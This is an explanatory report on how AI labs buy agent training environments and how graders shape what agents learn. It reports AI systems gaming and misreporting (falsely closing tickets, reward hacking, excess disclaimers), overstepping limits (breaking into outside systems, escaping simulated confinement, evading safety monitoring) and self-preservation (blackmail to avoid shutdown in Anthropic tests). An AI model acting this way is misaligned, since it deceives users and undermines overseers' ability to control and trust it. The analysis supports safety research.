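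### What people use AI for

Programming looks much less overrepresented when agent tasks are compared with what people ask current models to do, rather than with employment. In the June edition of its Economic Index, the latest available, Anthropic (2026) reported that computer and mathematical work accounts for roughly 30% of Claude use. It also reported that this work makes up 4% of US employment, well below Wang and colleagues' figure of 7.6%. Both cite the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and neither explains the difference.

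| Yardstick | Computer and mathematical work | Management |
|---|---|---|
| US employment | 4% (Anthropic) or 7.6% (Wang and colleagues) | 7% (Anthropic) |
| Claude use | About 30% | 4% |
| Public agent benchmarks | By far the largest share | 1.4% |

In 2025, OpenAI economists and David Deming of Harvard analyzed 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations. Practical guidance made up 28.3%, writing 28.1% and searches for information 21.3%, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. OpenAI described coding as a niche activity in a statement quoted by The Independent. The same three uses still led in August 2026, when OpenAI's *From asking to doing* reported that people were more than twice as likely at work as outside it to have ChatGPT produce something or complete a task.

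These figures leave out many of the people most likely to use agents. They cover only accounts that individuals manage, and they exclude Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that business and technical uses are probably underrepresented. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that written and visual material is the largest category of work use, but the company thinks Codex is drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. A lab guided only by ChatGPT conversations would probably buy too few coding tasks.

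The usage data also includes personal requests, which employment-based measures leave out. According to Anthropic's June report, about 35% of weekday conversations and nearly half of weekend conversations in its chat product and Cowork, an agent product, are personal. Work conversations in these products most often produce documents and reports (20%), explanations (9%) and email drafts (7%).

How common a task appears depends on when a lab measures and what it counts. Tax requests were eight times as common on April 14, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Among work conversations, one that produces an app typically uses more than 15 times as many tokens as one that produces an explanation, so counting tokens instead of conversations would make app building look far more important. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that its coding agent, Claude Code, splits a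 job into many smaller calls to the model, and that the classifier treats each call as a separate task.

### Employment, pay and usage as targets

A lab that wants representative tasks must first decide what they should represent. In this invented example, a lab is buying 1,000 tasks and can choose among three jobs. Programmers make 75% of current requests, clerks 15% and managers 10%.

| Job | Share of workers | Hourly pay | Tasks based on employment | Tasks based on total pay | Tasks based on current requests |
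|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 60% | $20 | 600 | 333 | 150 |
| Manager | 30% | $60 | 300 | 500 | 100 |
| Programmer | 10% | $60 | 100 | 167 | 750 |

Employment is the natural target if the goal is to help as many workers as possible. Total pay, which Wang and colleagues also use, gives more weight to the work that employers spend the most on. Current requests suit a lab that mainly wants to keep its existing customers. A vendor's tasks could match one of these targets exactly and still be far from the other two.

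Each target also has a flaw. Employment figures include nurses and truck drivers, much of whose work a software agent can't do. Pay doesn't show which work people want to hand over. Usage depends on what people believe the model can already do. Managers were 23% of respondents to Anthropic's survey, but management tasks were only 4% of sessions. Many respondents said AI lacks judgment and management skills, so some may never ask it for help with work that needs them.

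Usage can also reflect a lab's earlier training choices. If a lab trains its model mainly on code, programmers will find it more useful than other people do. Their requests will then dominate the usage data, and the lab may take this as a reason to buy more coding environments.

These measures can diverge even within one profession, as a study of scientists shows. Anthropic examined 207,049 research sessions with Claude, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of the sessions and an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time, but the scientists surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. A vendor that followed the session counts would build many data analysis tasks, when matching the scientists' ranking would mean putting more work into the other two activities.

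Auriel's advice to favor work worth $200 an hour over work worth $15 comes closest to using pay as the target. The expensive work includes contract negotiation strategy and compliance risk assessment, and the cheap work includes filling in templates and basic data entry.

The advice is a practitioner's opinion, without measurements to support it. Following it would push a vendor toward tasks unlike most current requests. Tasks on Claude.ai in February came from occupations that pay an average of $47.90 an hour, according to Anthropic's March report, though that figure covers whole occupations and doesn't show what a particular task was worth. The expensive examples are also harder to grade. A program can check whether an agent filled in a template correctly, but a company might not know for months whether a negotiation strategy was any good.

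A lab that chooses usage as its target still can't simply train on its users' requests. Most records from a live product contain one attempt per request, made by an earlier version of the model. GRPO requires several attempts at the same task by the current model, so someone still has to build an environment where the task can be restarted. The records are most useful for deciding which environments to build.

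### Messy work and fake offices

Even if a set of tasks covers the right subjects in the right proportions, the tasks may be simpler than real work. In Wang and colleagues' sample, 27.0% of the benchmark tasks require only one activity, and 8.5% draw on more than three job families. The team found that automatically generated benchmarks often contain only simplified fragments of work, while tasks written by people tend to combine more fields and activities.

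Benchmark tasks also typically give the agent a complete instruction at the start. Some real work happens that way. In Anthropic's June data, the median Claude Code session that produces a blog post contains one human prompt, but the median blog conversation in chat and Cowork has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In some of those rounds the user may be correcting a poor draft, and in others the user may be changing the brief after seeing the first version. A task with one fixed instruction gives the agent no practice at handling either.

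The software in an environment can also differ from the software people use at work. Auriel W has seen environments that allow actions the real product lacks, so the agent learns to rely on a shortcut that its users won't have. In others, a slow request returns a default value instead of an error, so the agent never learns to retry.

Auriel, in *Your Data Screams "This Is a Simulation" and the Model Acts Accordingly*, adds that models detect when an environment is fake and behave worse as a result. The giveaway may be a nonsense email address, or the same three-part server setup copied into every scenario. Auriel says the model may then search the web for the answer because it recognizes the task from an open-source project, exploit the grader, or put in little effort. Training then reinforces whichever of these behaviors the grader rewards.

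Auriel's remedy is to add detail from real workplaces. An environment for a copywriter, for example, should include real brand guidelines, information about competitors and data on how past work performed. Auriel bases this advice on experience, claiming in *You never spend time with your model and we can ALL tell* to have inspected thousands of rollouts. But neither post compares detailed environments with crude ones, and a model that cheats in a crude environment may do so because the grader is crude too.

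The notes that Anthropic's Mythos Preview wrote to an imaginary reviewer fit the idea that a model can learn to behave as if someone were grading it, but they don't show that unrealistic details were the cause. A lab could test this by running the same model on two copies of a task that differ only in whether the names, email addresses and other surface details are realistic or obviously invented. If the model cheats more often in the invented copy, Auriel's explanation is probably right.

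Some startups that shut down now sell their old Slack messages, emails and code to firms that build training environments, according to a Forbes report relayed by Futurism. SimpleClosure, which helps companies close, says it has processed nearly 100 such deals in the past year and recovered more than $1 million for the founders. Ali Ansari of Micro1 says AI companies now realize they need the noise of real workplaces to test models accurately.

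These archives make the conditions of tasks more realistic, but they do less for coverage or frequency. They contain real typos, abandoned plans and half-finished conversations, but they come from companies that failed. A lab that relied heavily on them could end up with many realistic tasks about running out of money and few about the routine work of a large, stable business. The messages also come from identifiable people, and privacy experts doubt that sellers always anonymize them properly.

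### Does practice carry over to other work?

A lab may not need representative tasks if its model can learn a skill in one setting and use it in another. For example, a coding task might teach an agent to plan, check its work and recover from errors, all of which would also help with accounting.

Price affects how much carryover a lab needs. Suppose a coding task costs $400 and an accounting task costs $1,600. If the lab cares only about accounting, coding tasks are the better purchase if each one improves accounting by more than a quarter as much as an accounting task would. A lab that also values coding would need less carryover than that.

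Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, tested how well training carries over between four simple environments. They trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on one environment at a time, for 150 steps, and measured its success on the other three. They repeated each run three times and averaged the last four saved versions of the model.

| Training environment | What the agent does | Information to process | Planning complexity | Performance on other environments |
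|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Finds a product to buy | High (3,063) | Low (33.9) | Medium |
| Sokoban | Pushes a box across a grid | High (3,114) | High (44.0) | High |
| ALFWorld | Does household chores described in text | Low (1,572) | Medium (42.0) | Low |
| SciWorld | Runs laboratory experiments described in text | Medium (2,851) | High (43.5) | High |

Training on the Sokoban puzzle prepared the model better for SciWorld, where an agent handles objects in a laboratory, than training on ALFWorld, where it does much the same in a house. Liu and colleagues think the amount of information the agent has to sort through and the amount of planning the task requires matter more than realism.

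Comparing four environments is not enough to separate these causes. The planning scores for ALFWorld and SciWorld differ by only 1.5 points, yet their results are at opposite ends of the scale. The evidence about information is stronger because the team also ran an experiment. When they added small amounts of irrelevant text to what the agent saw, without changing the task, performance on other environments consistently improved.

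This result supports only part of the case for unrepresentative tasks. It suggests that a task's subject can be artificial, but also that clutter helps, and clutter is one of the realistic conditions Auriel wants. A vendor might therefore do more good by adding irrelevant emails to a simple task than by building a faithful copy of a rare office program.

In the study's preliminary experiments, as a model's scores rose on the environment it was trained on, its scores fell on environments left out of training. Much of what the team calls generalization is therefore the model losing less of its existing ability, rather than gaining a new one. This is a reason for labs to be cautious about buying tasks because they are cheap, since practice on coding tasks, for example, could make a model worse at accounting.

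Large models trained on many kinds of tasks at once may behave differently. More encouragingly, Reflection's model improved at web search during a stretch of training without search tasks. But neither result shows whether training in a simulation improves work for real users. All four of Liu and colleagues' environments, including those used for testing, were simulations, and Reflection's result comes from a benchmark.

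### Are vendors responsible for the mismatch?

The skew in public benchmarks is weak evidence against vendors. Researchers published most of the 43 benchmarks openly, and no lab paid them for each accepted task, but they still concentrated on programming. Wang and colleagues attribute this to "methodological convenience", meaning that researchers prefer work with clear instructions and easily verified results. If convenience can produce the skew without a vendor, a similar skew in purchased tasks wouldn't show that payment caused it.

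Labs may also order coding tasks because their customers pay for coding. Programming is the most common use of Claude, and the share of computer and mathematical tasks in Anthropic's API traffic rose by 14% from August 2025 to February 2026. A lab with customers like these has a sound business reason to buy more coding tasks than would match coding's share of employment, and a vendor that delivers them is doing what the lab wants.

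Vendor incentives could still worsen the mismatch within each field. A lab might order accounting tasks in sensible proportions and receive mostly reconciliations, because those have one correct answer, and no conversations with clients. Data on broad job families can't reveal this. Labs could produce a similar pattern by buying tasks because models fail them, since that would exclude common requests that models usually complete. Distinguishing the two explanations therefore requires more specific predictions.

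| Explanation | What a lab would find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Labs order what sells | Orders change when revenue moves to another field, and deliveries match the orders |
| Gradable work is easier to build | Labs' own environments have the same skew, which shrinks as graders improve |
| Skills carry over | Models trained on unrepresentative tasks do about as well on real requests as models trained on representative ones |
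| Vendors serve the acceptance tests | Deliveries are less representative than the orders, especially when the lab pays per accepted task |

More than one of these can be true. A lab could isolate the effect of payment by ordering the same kind of accounting tasks under two contracts, one paying for each accepted task and the other paying for experts' hours. Mercor already offers both. The lab would have to keep the specification, graders and total budget the same, and assign vendors to the contracts at random so that the better vendors didn't all end up under the same contract. Accountants who didn't know which contract a task came from would then compare both batches with a sample of real requests.

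If the two batches were equally unrepresentative, payment per accepted task wouldn't be the cause. If the batch bought per task were clearly less representative, the lab could train one copy of its model on each batch and test both on real requests that neither had seen. The two copies would perform about equally well if the vendor's incentives had distorted the tasks without doing users much harm.

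## What does an agent learn to treat as helpful?

A task can match real work in subject, frequency and conditions and still teach an agent the wrong behavior, because training reinforces whatever scores well. If the instruction asks for a refund but the grader checks something else, the agent learns to do what the grader checks.

Labs first taught chatbots to be helpful mainly through people's preferences. In preference training, raters see two replies to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give every reply a score r that predicts these choices:

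chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Raters should prefer a reply that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. Raters make mistakes, and they can prefer a confident or flattering reply to a correct one. But they can respond to anything in a reply, so they can reward the model for asking a sensible question or admitting a doubt even though nobody listed that behavior in advance.

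In a purchased task, "helpful" means whatever the grader passes. The score depends only on what whoever wrote the grader thought to check, so that person partly determines what the model learns to treat as helpful. Labs also use preference training, but graders have more influence as labs train on more graded tasks.

### Closing a ticket without solving the problem

Auriel W describes an environment that rewards a customer support agent for changing a ticket's status from "open" to "resolved", whether or not the customer still has the problem. The agent learns that the quickest way to score is to click "resolve".

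The GRPO formula shows how strongly such a grader would reinforce or discourage each behavior. In this invented example, a customer needs a refund and the agent makes 16 attempts, or rollouts. In four, it issues the refund and closes the ticket. In eight, it closes the ticket without issuing the refund. In the last four, it can't work out how to issue the refund, so it tells the customer and leaves the ticket open. The table gives the advantage of each rollout under two graders.

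| What the agent did | Rollouts | Grader checks the ticket's status | Grader checks that the refund went through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunded the customer and closed the ticket | 4 | +0.58 | +1.73 |
| Closed the ticket only | 8 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| Left the ticket open and admitted the failure | 4 | −1.73 | −0.58 |

The status check is defective because it passes work that it should fail. Training on it makes false closures more likely and discourages honest failures most of all. The refund check passes only good work, so a lab would call it sound. But it is also narrow, because it gives a false closure and an honest admission the same score, even though the customer would much rather hear today that the refund hasn't gone through than discover it next month.

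A defective grader is usually not what the lab ordered, but a narrow one may be, because a single yes-or-no check is cheap for the vendor to build and easy to verify at delivery.

### What a check of the end state leaves out

Many graders check only the state of the environment when the agent stops, so they can miss at least five behaviors that users care about.

| What a user may want | Example | Likely score |
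|---|---|---|
| A clarifying question | Two customers share a name, and the agent asks which one to refund | Fail, if the rollout ends with the question |
| A refusal | The refund would break company policy, so the agent declines | Fail, unless the author planned for a refusal |
| A report of partial failure | The agent updates nine records out of ten and says which one it missed | The same as for an agent that hides the miss |
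| Staying in scope | The agent changes one record and leaves the others alone | The same as for an agent that also changed records nobody checks |
| Work that others can maintain | The agent writes clear code in the project's usual style | The same as for tangled code that passes the tests |

These scores follow from how end-state graders work. Nobody outside the labs can count how many purchased graders have the same gaps. A thorough author can close some of the gaps, for instance by having the grader compare the whole database before and after the rollout, which would catch stray changes.

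### Asking before acting

Whether an agent should ask a question depends on what a wrong guess would cost. Suppose its best guess about the user's wishes is right with probability q, a wrong result costs the user L minutes, and answering a question costs c minutes. Asking is worthwhile when

(1 − q) × L > c

If a two-minute question could save an hour of rework, the agent should ask whenever its guess has more than a one in 30 chance of being wrong. In an environment with nobody to answer, asking brings no reward, so the agent does best by guessing, even when its guess has only a one in 20 chance of being right.

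*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the missing information matters. Its 100 software projects are based on real jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and clients had paid at least $4,000 for each job. The coding agent starts with an incomplete request and can question a simulated client, a language model that has the full requirements. Another model checks each reply for accuracy before the agent sees it. The agent then builds the software without further help and passes only if the software passes every acceptance test.

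| Model | No contact with the client | After asking questions | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62.3% of the gap between no contact and full requirements for the first model, and 51.5% for the second. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models tested, completing 67% of the projects after asking.

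Several members of the team work at Upwork, which has an interest in knowing what agents can do on its platform. A more important limit is that the agents had instructions to ask for clarification, so the results don't show whether they would have asked unprompted. The simulated client was also unusually patient, answering every question and letting the agents ask as many as they liked.

Other work suggests that agents don't reliably ask questions when nobody tells them to. *CONTRA* (2026), which introduces a method for choosing questions in coding work, reports that models left to decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions. It also reports that an alternative, which looks for disagreements among several draft programs, asks many unnecessary ones. *Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that too many questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result, and that irrelevant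 answers can offset whatever the agent gains.

Training can make an agent better at deciding when to ask a clarifying question. In one test, an agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question before answering 85.6% of vague instructions. Across both vague and complete instructions, it correctly judged whether a question was needed 83.95% of the time.

None of this shows that purchased tasks made agents reluctant to ask questions. Agents may fail to ask because they are bad at noticing what they haven't been told. To find out whether the tasks are responsible, researchers would have to train two copies of a model, one on tasks with fixed, complete instructions and one on tasks where asking a question can help, and then give both the same vague requests.

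### Admitting that a task can't be done

There is better evidence that a narrow reward can discourage a model from saying "I don't know". In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models on competition math problems. In ordinary training, a correct answer earned 1 and anything else earned 0. They invited the model in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if necessary, but under this scoring that reply could never earn more than a guess.

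The team tested the models on unanswerable questions before and after training, and refusals fell substantially. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and only 8% afterwards. The grader marked correct answers correctly, but none of the training problems called for a refusal.

Shi and colleagues then made 10% of the training problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a number the solver needed, and rewarded "I don't know" on those.

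| Model | Refusals after ordinary training | Refusals with 10% unanswerable problems | Accuracy on solvable problems (MATH-500), ordinary training | Accuracy with 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 70% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 72% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 43% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 70% | 70% |

This repair lowered accuracy only slightly on some tests but more on others, by up to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems. It barely affected the smallest model, which needed a mixture with 30% unanswerable problems.

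The improvement carried over to factual questions that have no answer, such as where all aliens live. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of these, up from 9% with ordinary training. But a model that refused every factual question would score even higher, and all five accuracy tests used math. The results therefore don't show whether the model also began to refuse factual questions it could have answered.

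The rewards help explain why accuracy can suffer. Let q be the chance that a problem is unanswerable and a the chance that the model would answer correctly if it weren't. Answering earns (1 − q) × a on average, and refusing earns q. Refusing therefore pays better when

q > a ÷ (1 + a)

If a model answers 80% of solvable problems correctly, refusing earns more expected reward than attempting an answer when the model's estimated chance that the problem is impossible is above 44%. If it answers only 5% correctly, that threshold falls to about 5%. Labs buy many tasks with pass rates near 5%, so adding impossible tasks to these could teach an agent to give up on difficult but solvable ones. A lab could reduce this effect by giving a smaller reward for a correct refusal. Lowering the reward from 1 to 0.2, for example, raises the 5% threshold to 20%.

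Agents also need to report failures partway through a job, and a crude reward for candor can backfire. Mythos Preview, the model on which Anthropic discarded three days of training, had learned to collect a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. Suppose an agent attaches the same warning to 100 reports, ten of which contain an error. Each report still has a 10% chance of containing an error, so the warning doesn't help a reader find the ten. To reward useful honesty, a grader has to check that the failure the agent admits matches the one that occurred.

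The same model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in environments whose prompts mentioned a reviewer, and later did so in tasks whose prompts didn't. A behavior that suits one grader can therefore appear in tasks where it makes no sense.

### Staying in scope

An agent that gets credit only for finishing has little reason to avoid side effects that nobody scores. In a later assessment, Anthropic examines four serious examples, in which Claude models gained access to other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the evaluations and left that access open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models could attack.

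Anthropic identifies both recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task, and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, in the models' behavior. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of that episode with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

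These cases fit the idea that training on task completion makes agents care too little about limits. But when Anthropic looked for the cause of the biased reasoning, it found no single one. The biased reasoning appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it. Anthropic also found that adding environments designed to teach good behavior reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

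Newer models still act outside their permitted limits, though less often. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models' output correctly described the scenario as a simulation before they acted.

### Code that passes its tests

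Software offers the clearest comparison between a grader's verdict and a user's. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged Into Main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked open-source maintainers to review AI-written code. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. For the main results, METR counted only patches that passed the benchmark's automatic tests as candidates for merging (acceptance into the project).

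Reviewers disagree about what is good enough, so METR also gave the maintainers human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 points below the automatic grader's. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

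They rejected patches for different kinds of reasons. Some didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, so the tests had passed work that was wrong. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards, which the tests didn't measure. The first group shows a defective grader and the second a narrow one. (OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many tests with the opposite defect of rejecting correct solutions.)

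The main improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 was that patches that would once have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on quality. That is roughly what one would expect if training first improved the part of the job that tests can measure. But quality also improved later, between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. The agents also got only one attempt, while human developers revise their code after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. However, METR's maintainers made allowances for the agents by waiving the usual requirement to include tests with a patch.

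The changes were also small. The human patches averaged about 17 changed lines, compared with more than 500 in an earlier, much smaller METR study, in which METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. Clumsy code that is a nuisance in a 17-line patch may take the next developer days to fix in a 500-line patch.

Under GRPO, a clean patch and a messy one in the same group get the same advantage if both pass the tests. Auriel similarly warns about rewards so coarse that an excellent action and a mediocre one both earn +1. Training can still favor clean code if it tends to pass more often, but only as a side effect of rewarding passes.

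### Training on graders that can be cheated

An agent trained with a narrow grader fails to learn something useful. If the grader is defective, the agent can learn to cheat, and may then cheat on other tasks.

To study this, Anthropic trained a large model from its Opus class on 80 real reinforcement learning environments known to be hackable. Models had hacked some of them during at least one actual training run, and quality reviews had shown that the others could be hacked. The resulting model was strongly driven to score well and would take potentially harmful actions to do so.

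Anthropic then placed the trained model in simulations based on recent security incidents, with another language model simulating the computer systems. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated confinement and attack simulated systems, including those of outside organizations. It would also tamper with its own reward and repeatedly try to get around safety monitoring. Neither the model before this training nor any of the several publicly available Claude models Anthropic tested misbehaved as much in the same cybersecurity simulations.

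The model cheated most on impossible tasks, which reportedly raised its hacking rate from 37% to 97%. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a similar result from researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, who made impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. Anthropic now asks its evaluation partners to confirm that every exercise is solvable, because an agent that can't finish a task as intended often looks for another way.

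Impossible tasks are more harmful in training than they first appear, because an honest attempt always scores zero and any reward must come from a trick or a grading error. Among impossible tasks, a filter that requires at least one success therefore keeps only those that reward a trick or an error.

An agent may not regard its exploit as cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, cites a count by the researcher Kunvar Thaman in which the model's written reasoning included an explicit justification in 72% of reward hacking episodes. Thaman takes this as a sign that models often treat exploits as legitimate problem-solving. If so, some models have learned to treat passing a test as the help the user wanted. But written reasoning is uncertain evidence of what a model believes. Anthropic says it was too quick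 to accept its models' stated belief that the systems they attacked were simulated.

A model may also learn to represent its grader and act on what it believes the grader rewards, which OpenAI calls reward-seeking. OpenAI reports that versions of several frontier models saved partway through training reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward. Such a model might do good work on a well-graded task but behave differently when it believes nobody will score part of the work.

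The 80-environment experiment shows that a concentrated set of hackable environments can do serious harm, but not how the harm changes as their share shrinks. Its relevance to purchased tasks therefore depends on what share of them is hackable. Anthropic chose all 80 environments because they were hackable, whereas the 10% or more of its production mix that it flagged had faults of several kinds. Anthropic also does not say how many of the 80 came from vendors. To measure how the harm varies with the share of hackable environments, a lab could train copies of a model on mixtures with, say, 1%, 5% and 20% of them and run the same simulations on each copy.

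Anthropic itself says that flawed environments are not the only cause of misaligned behavior in its models or those of other companies.

### Gaps in a lab's own safety training

Some bad behavior has had little to do with graders. In tests of its Claude 4 models, Anthropic invented scenarios in which an AI agent could reach a goal or avoid being shut down by doing something unethical, and some models used blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) considers three explanations. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behavior. The behavior might have spread from other training, such as skills training. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned about AI characters from stories and other text.

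They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training at the time was ordinary chat without tools. That had worked for chatbots, but it gave the model little guidance on how to behave as an agent.

Several experiments support this explanation. When Anthropic trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant avoiding traps much like those in the test, the model's rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values. A set of chats in which the model advised people facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as a set about 28 times larger that imitated the test. Misbehavior also fell a little faster when Anthropic added descriptions of tools to its safety environments, even though the tools were never useful for the request.

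The case against the second explanation is less complete. Kutasov and colleagues found that models behaved better as reinforcement learning went on, which they take as a sign that such training wasn't causing the problem. But that experiment used environments designed to make the model less harmful. A model that improves in those environments could still get worse when trained on coding and office tasks.

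Even if a safety gap caused the blackmail, the growth of agent training exposed that gap. Kutasov and colleagues say labs can't assume that ordinary safety training will keep up as they add new kinds of environments. A vendor that sells a lab 5,000 perfectly graded accounting tasks could contribute to a safety gap without doing anything wrong, because the lab would be making the model more capable as an agent without giving it matching practice at behaving well.

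### Can labs put back what the graders omit?

A grader can omit some of what users want, as long as something else in training covers it. Rubrics, simulated users and separate alignment training can each cover part of what the grader omits.

A rubric lets a model score qualities that a program can't easily check, such as whether an agent explained its uncertainty or stayed within its instructions. It can cover all five behaviors in the earlier table, but deciding what to include is difficult. Auriel's *Your Rubric Was Written by Someone Who Has Never Done the Job* criticizes rubrics written by people who researched a profession for an afternoon. These rubrics check that a legal contract has the expected sections and a suitable length, while a senior lawyer would ask whether the clause that limits liability would hold up in court.

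The score also depends on how the lab combines the criteria. Suppose a ten-item rubric has nine items about format and one about the liability clause. If the score is the share of items met, a contract with a worthless clause can still get 90%. The lab could instead give no credit unless the clause is sound, but someone has to know which item to make mandatory. A badly chosen item can also do harm, as when a reward taught Mythos Preview to add too many disclaimers.

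A simulated user lets the agent ask questions, and the environment can reward a good question by scoring the better work that results. This only works if the user behaves plausibly. If the user volunteers everything, the agent learns that it doesn't need to ask. If the user is endlessly patient, the agent learns that it can ask about every detail without penalty. The lab could subtract a little from the score for each question, but the right amount depends on the user. A manager about to board a flight and a client paying for a custom program would differ greatly in how much they mind being interrupted.

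Li and colleagues had a separate model check whether each of the client's replies was accurate, complete and within the scope of the question. Even so, when the agents were later asked about requirements that the client had fully explained, they got 2.8 to 6.4% of them wrong, depending on the agent. An agent has to understand the reply as well as ask for it, so a reward for asking wouldn't be enough.

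Separate alignment training is attractive because a lab can do it without changing the vendor's tasks. Shi and colleagues' experiment is a small example, in which a few suitable problems restored a behavior that the rest of the training had suppressed. But the safety training has to resemble agent work in some respects. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Zvi quotes an earlier Anthropic paper about a model that had learned to reward hack. After safety training with ordinary chats, the model behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved on agent tasks. More varied safety training helped. It also helped to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable in that setting. The model still learned to hack, but the behavior didn't spread into other kinds of misconduct.

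Beren (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design*, doubts that better specifications can ever fully solve the problem. He argues that almost no reward for a complex task captures exactly what its designer wants, and that stronger optimization finds flaws nobody anticipated. On this view, each new rubric item or simulated customer is also something for the agent to exploit. Such additions can still improve a model's behavior even if the reward remains imperfect, but a lab has to keep checking them as its models improve.

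These remedies work better against narrow graders than defective ones. If an otherwise sound grader gives no credit for clarifying questions, a lab can use other training to teach the model to ask them, and the two kinds of training need not conflict. But if a grader rewards closing tickets without helping anyone, every run on that task reinforces the behavior that alignment training is meant to remove. Anthropic has some evidence that alignment environments can substantially reduce reward hacking. However, Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack in environments that encourage it, so the lab still has to find and fix the bad grader.

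## Can labs buy environments in a way that corrects the incentives?

A lab that repairs a bad grader protects its model, but the vendor has no reason to send fewer bad graders unless it loses money when the lab finds one. Labs can impose that cost by testing what a batch does to a model, inspecting it after delivery, demanding tasks drawn from real work, or paying for something other than acceptance. They can also stop buying environments and build them all themselves. All of these approaches have drawbacks, and vendors can learn to get around most of the approaches.

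### Training with and without a batch

To run an ablation, a lab starts from one saved version of its model and trains two copies for the same number of steps. One copy's training mix includes the vendor's tasks, and the other's replaces them with tasks the lab already owned. The lab then tests both copies on held-out tasks, which neither has seen. The difference in their scores estimates what the vendor's tasks added. Unlike a check at delivery, an ablation measures the effect on the model, so a contrived task gets credit if it teaches a useful skill.

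Huxiu reported in early November 2026 that Chinese labs had begun running ablations and blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be very poor. Later that month, Z Finance wrote that buyers now test one vendor at a time and drop the bad ones permanently. Both articles rely on unnamed insiders and may share sources.

Current training methods make ablations more practical. According to both articles, a lab can train a separate specialist model for each field and then merge their skills into one model. It can therefore test a batch of legal tasks on the legal specialist alone. Huxiu describes one team that divided its model into more than 20 basic abilities and 80 to 90 fields of use, then ran experiments to see which had improved.

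Ablations are still expensive. At Erdil and colleagues' figure of $480 in compute per task, one training run on 1,000 tasks costs $480,000. Training each of the two copies three times, to average out random variation, takes six runs and costs $2.88 million, nearly three times the price of the tasks at $1,000 each. That assumes $15 per million tokens. At $3, the six runs would cost $576,000.

The result may also be too noisy to use. Suppose the held-out test has 500 tasks and each copy passes about half. The standard error of the difference is then about 3.2 percentage points, so a useless batch could easily appear to add three points. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the audited tasks beat the original ones by 2.5 points. A lab would need about 6,300 test tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size, or somewhat fewer if it compared the copies task by task.

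Labs can save money by testing on a smaller model, but the results may not carry over to the large one. Z Finance says labs often judge data by eye or by a run on a very small model, and that one lab may praise a batch that another finds useless. Both labs could be right, because a task that is too hard for one model may suit another.

Overlap between vendors causes a different error. Suppose two vendors sell similar spreadsheet tasks, and training on either batch, or on both, raises the score by four points. If the lab removes only one batch, the score doesn't change. A lab that tested each batch this way would conclude that neither was worth buying, even though dropping both would lower the score by four points.

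Blacklisting gives vendors a strong reason to take care. The hurried team in the earlier example earned $5,000 a week more than a careful one, or $60,000 over 12 weeks. If a blacklisting would cost the vendor $500,000 in later profits, hurrying loses money on average once the chance of being caught exceeds 12%. But a permanent ban is harsh when good vendors can fail the test by bad luck. If a lab tests 20 good vendors and each has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that it bans at least one of them is 64%. A banned vendor could also sell its tasks through one of the middlemen Z Finance describes, who win orders but produce nothing themselves.

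### Selling practice for the test

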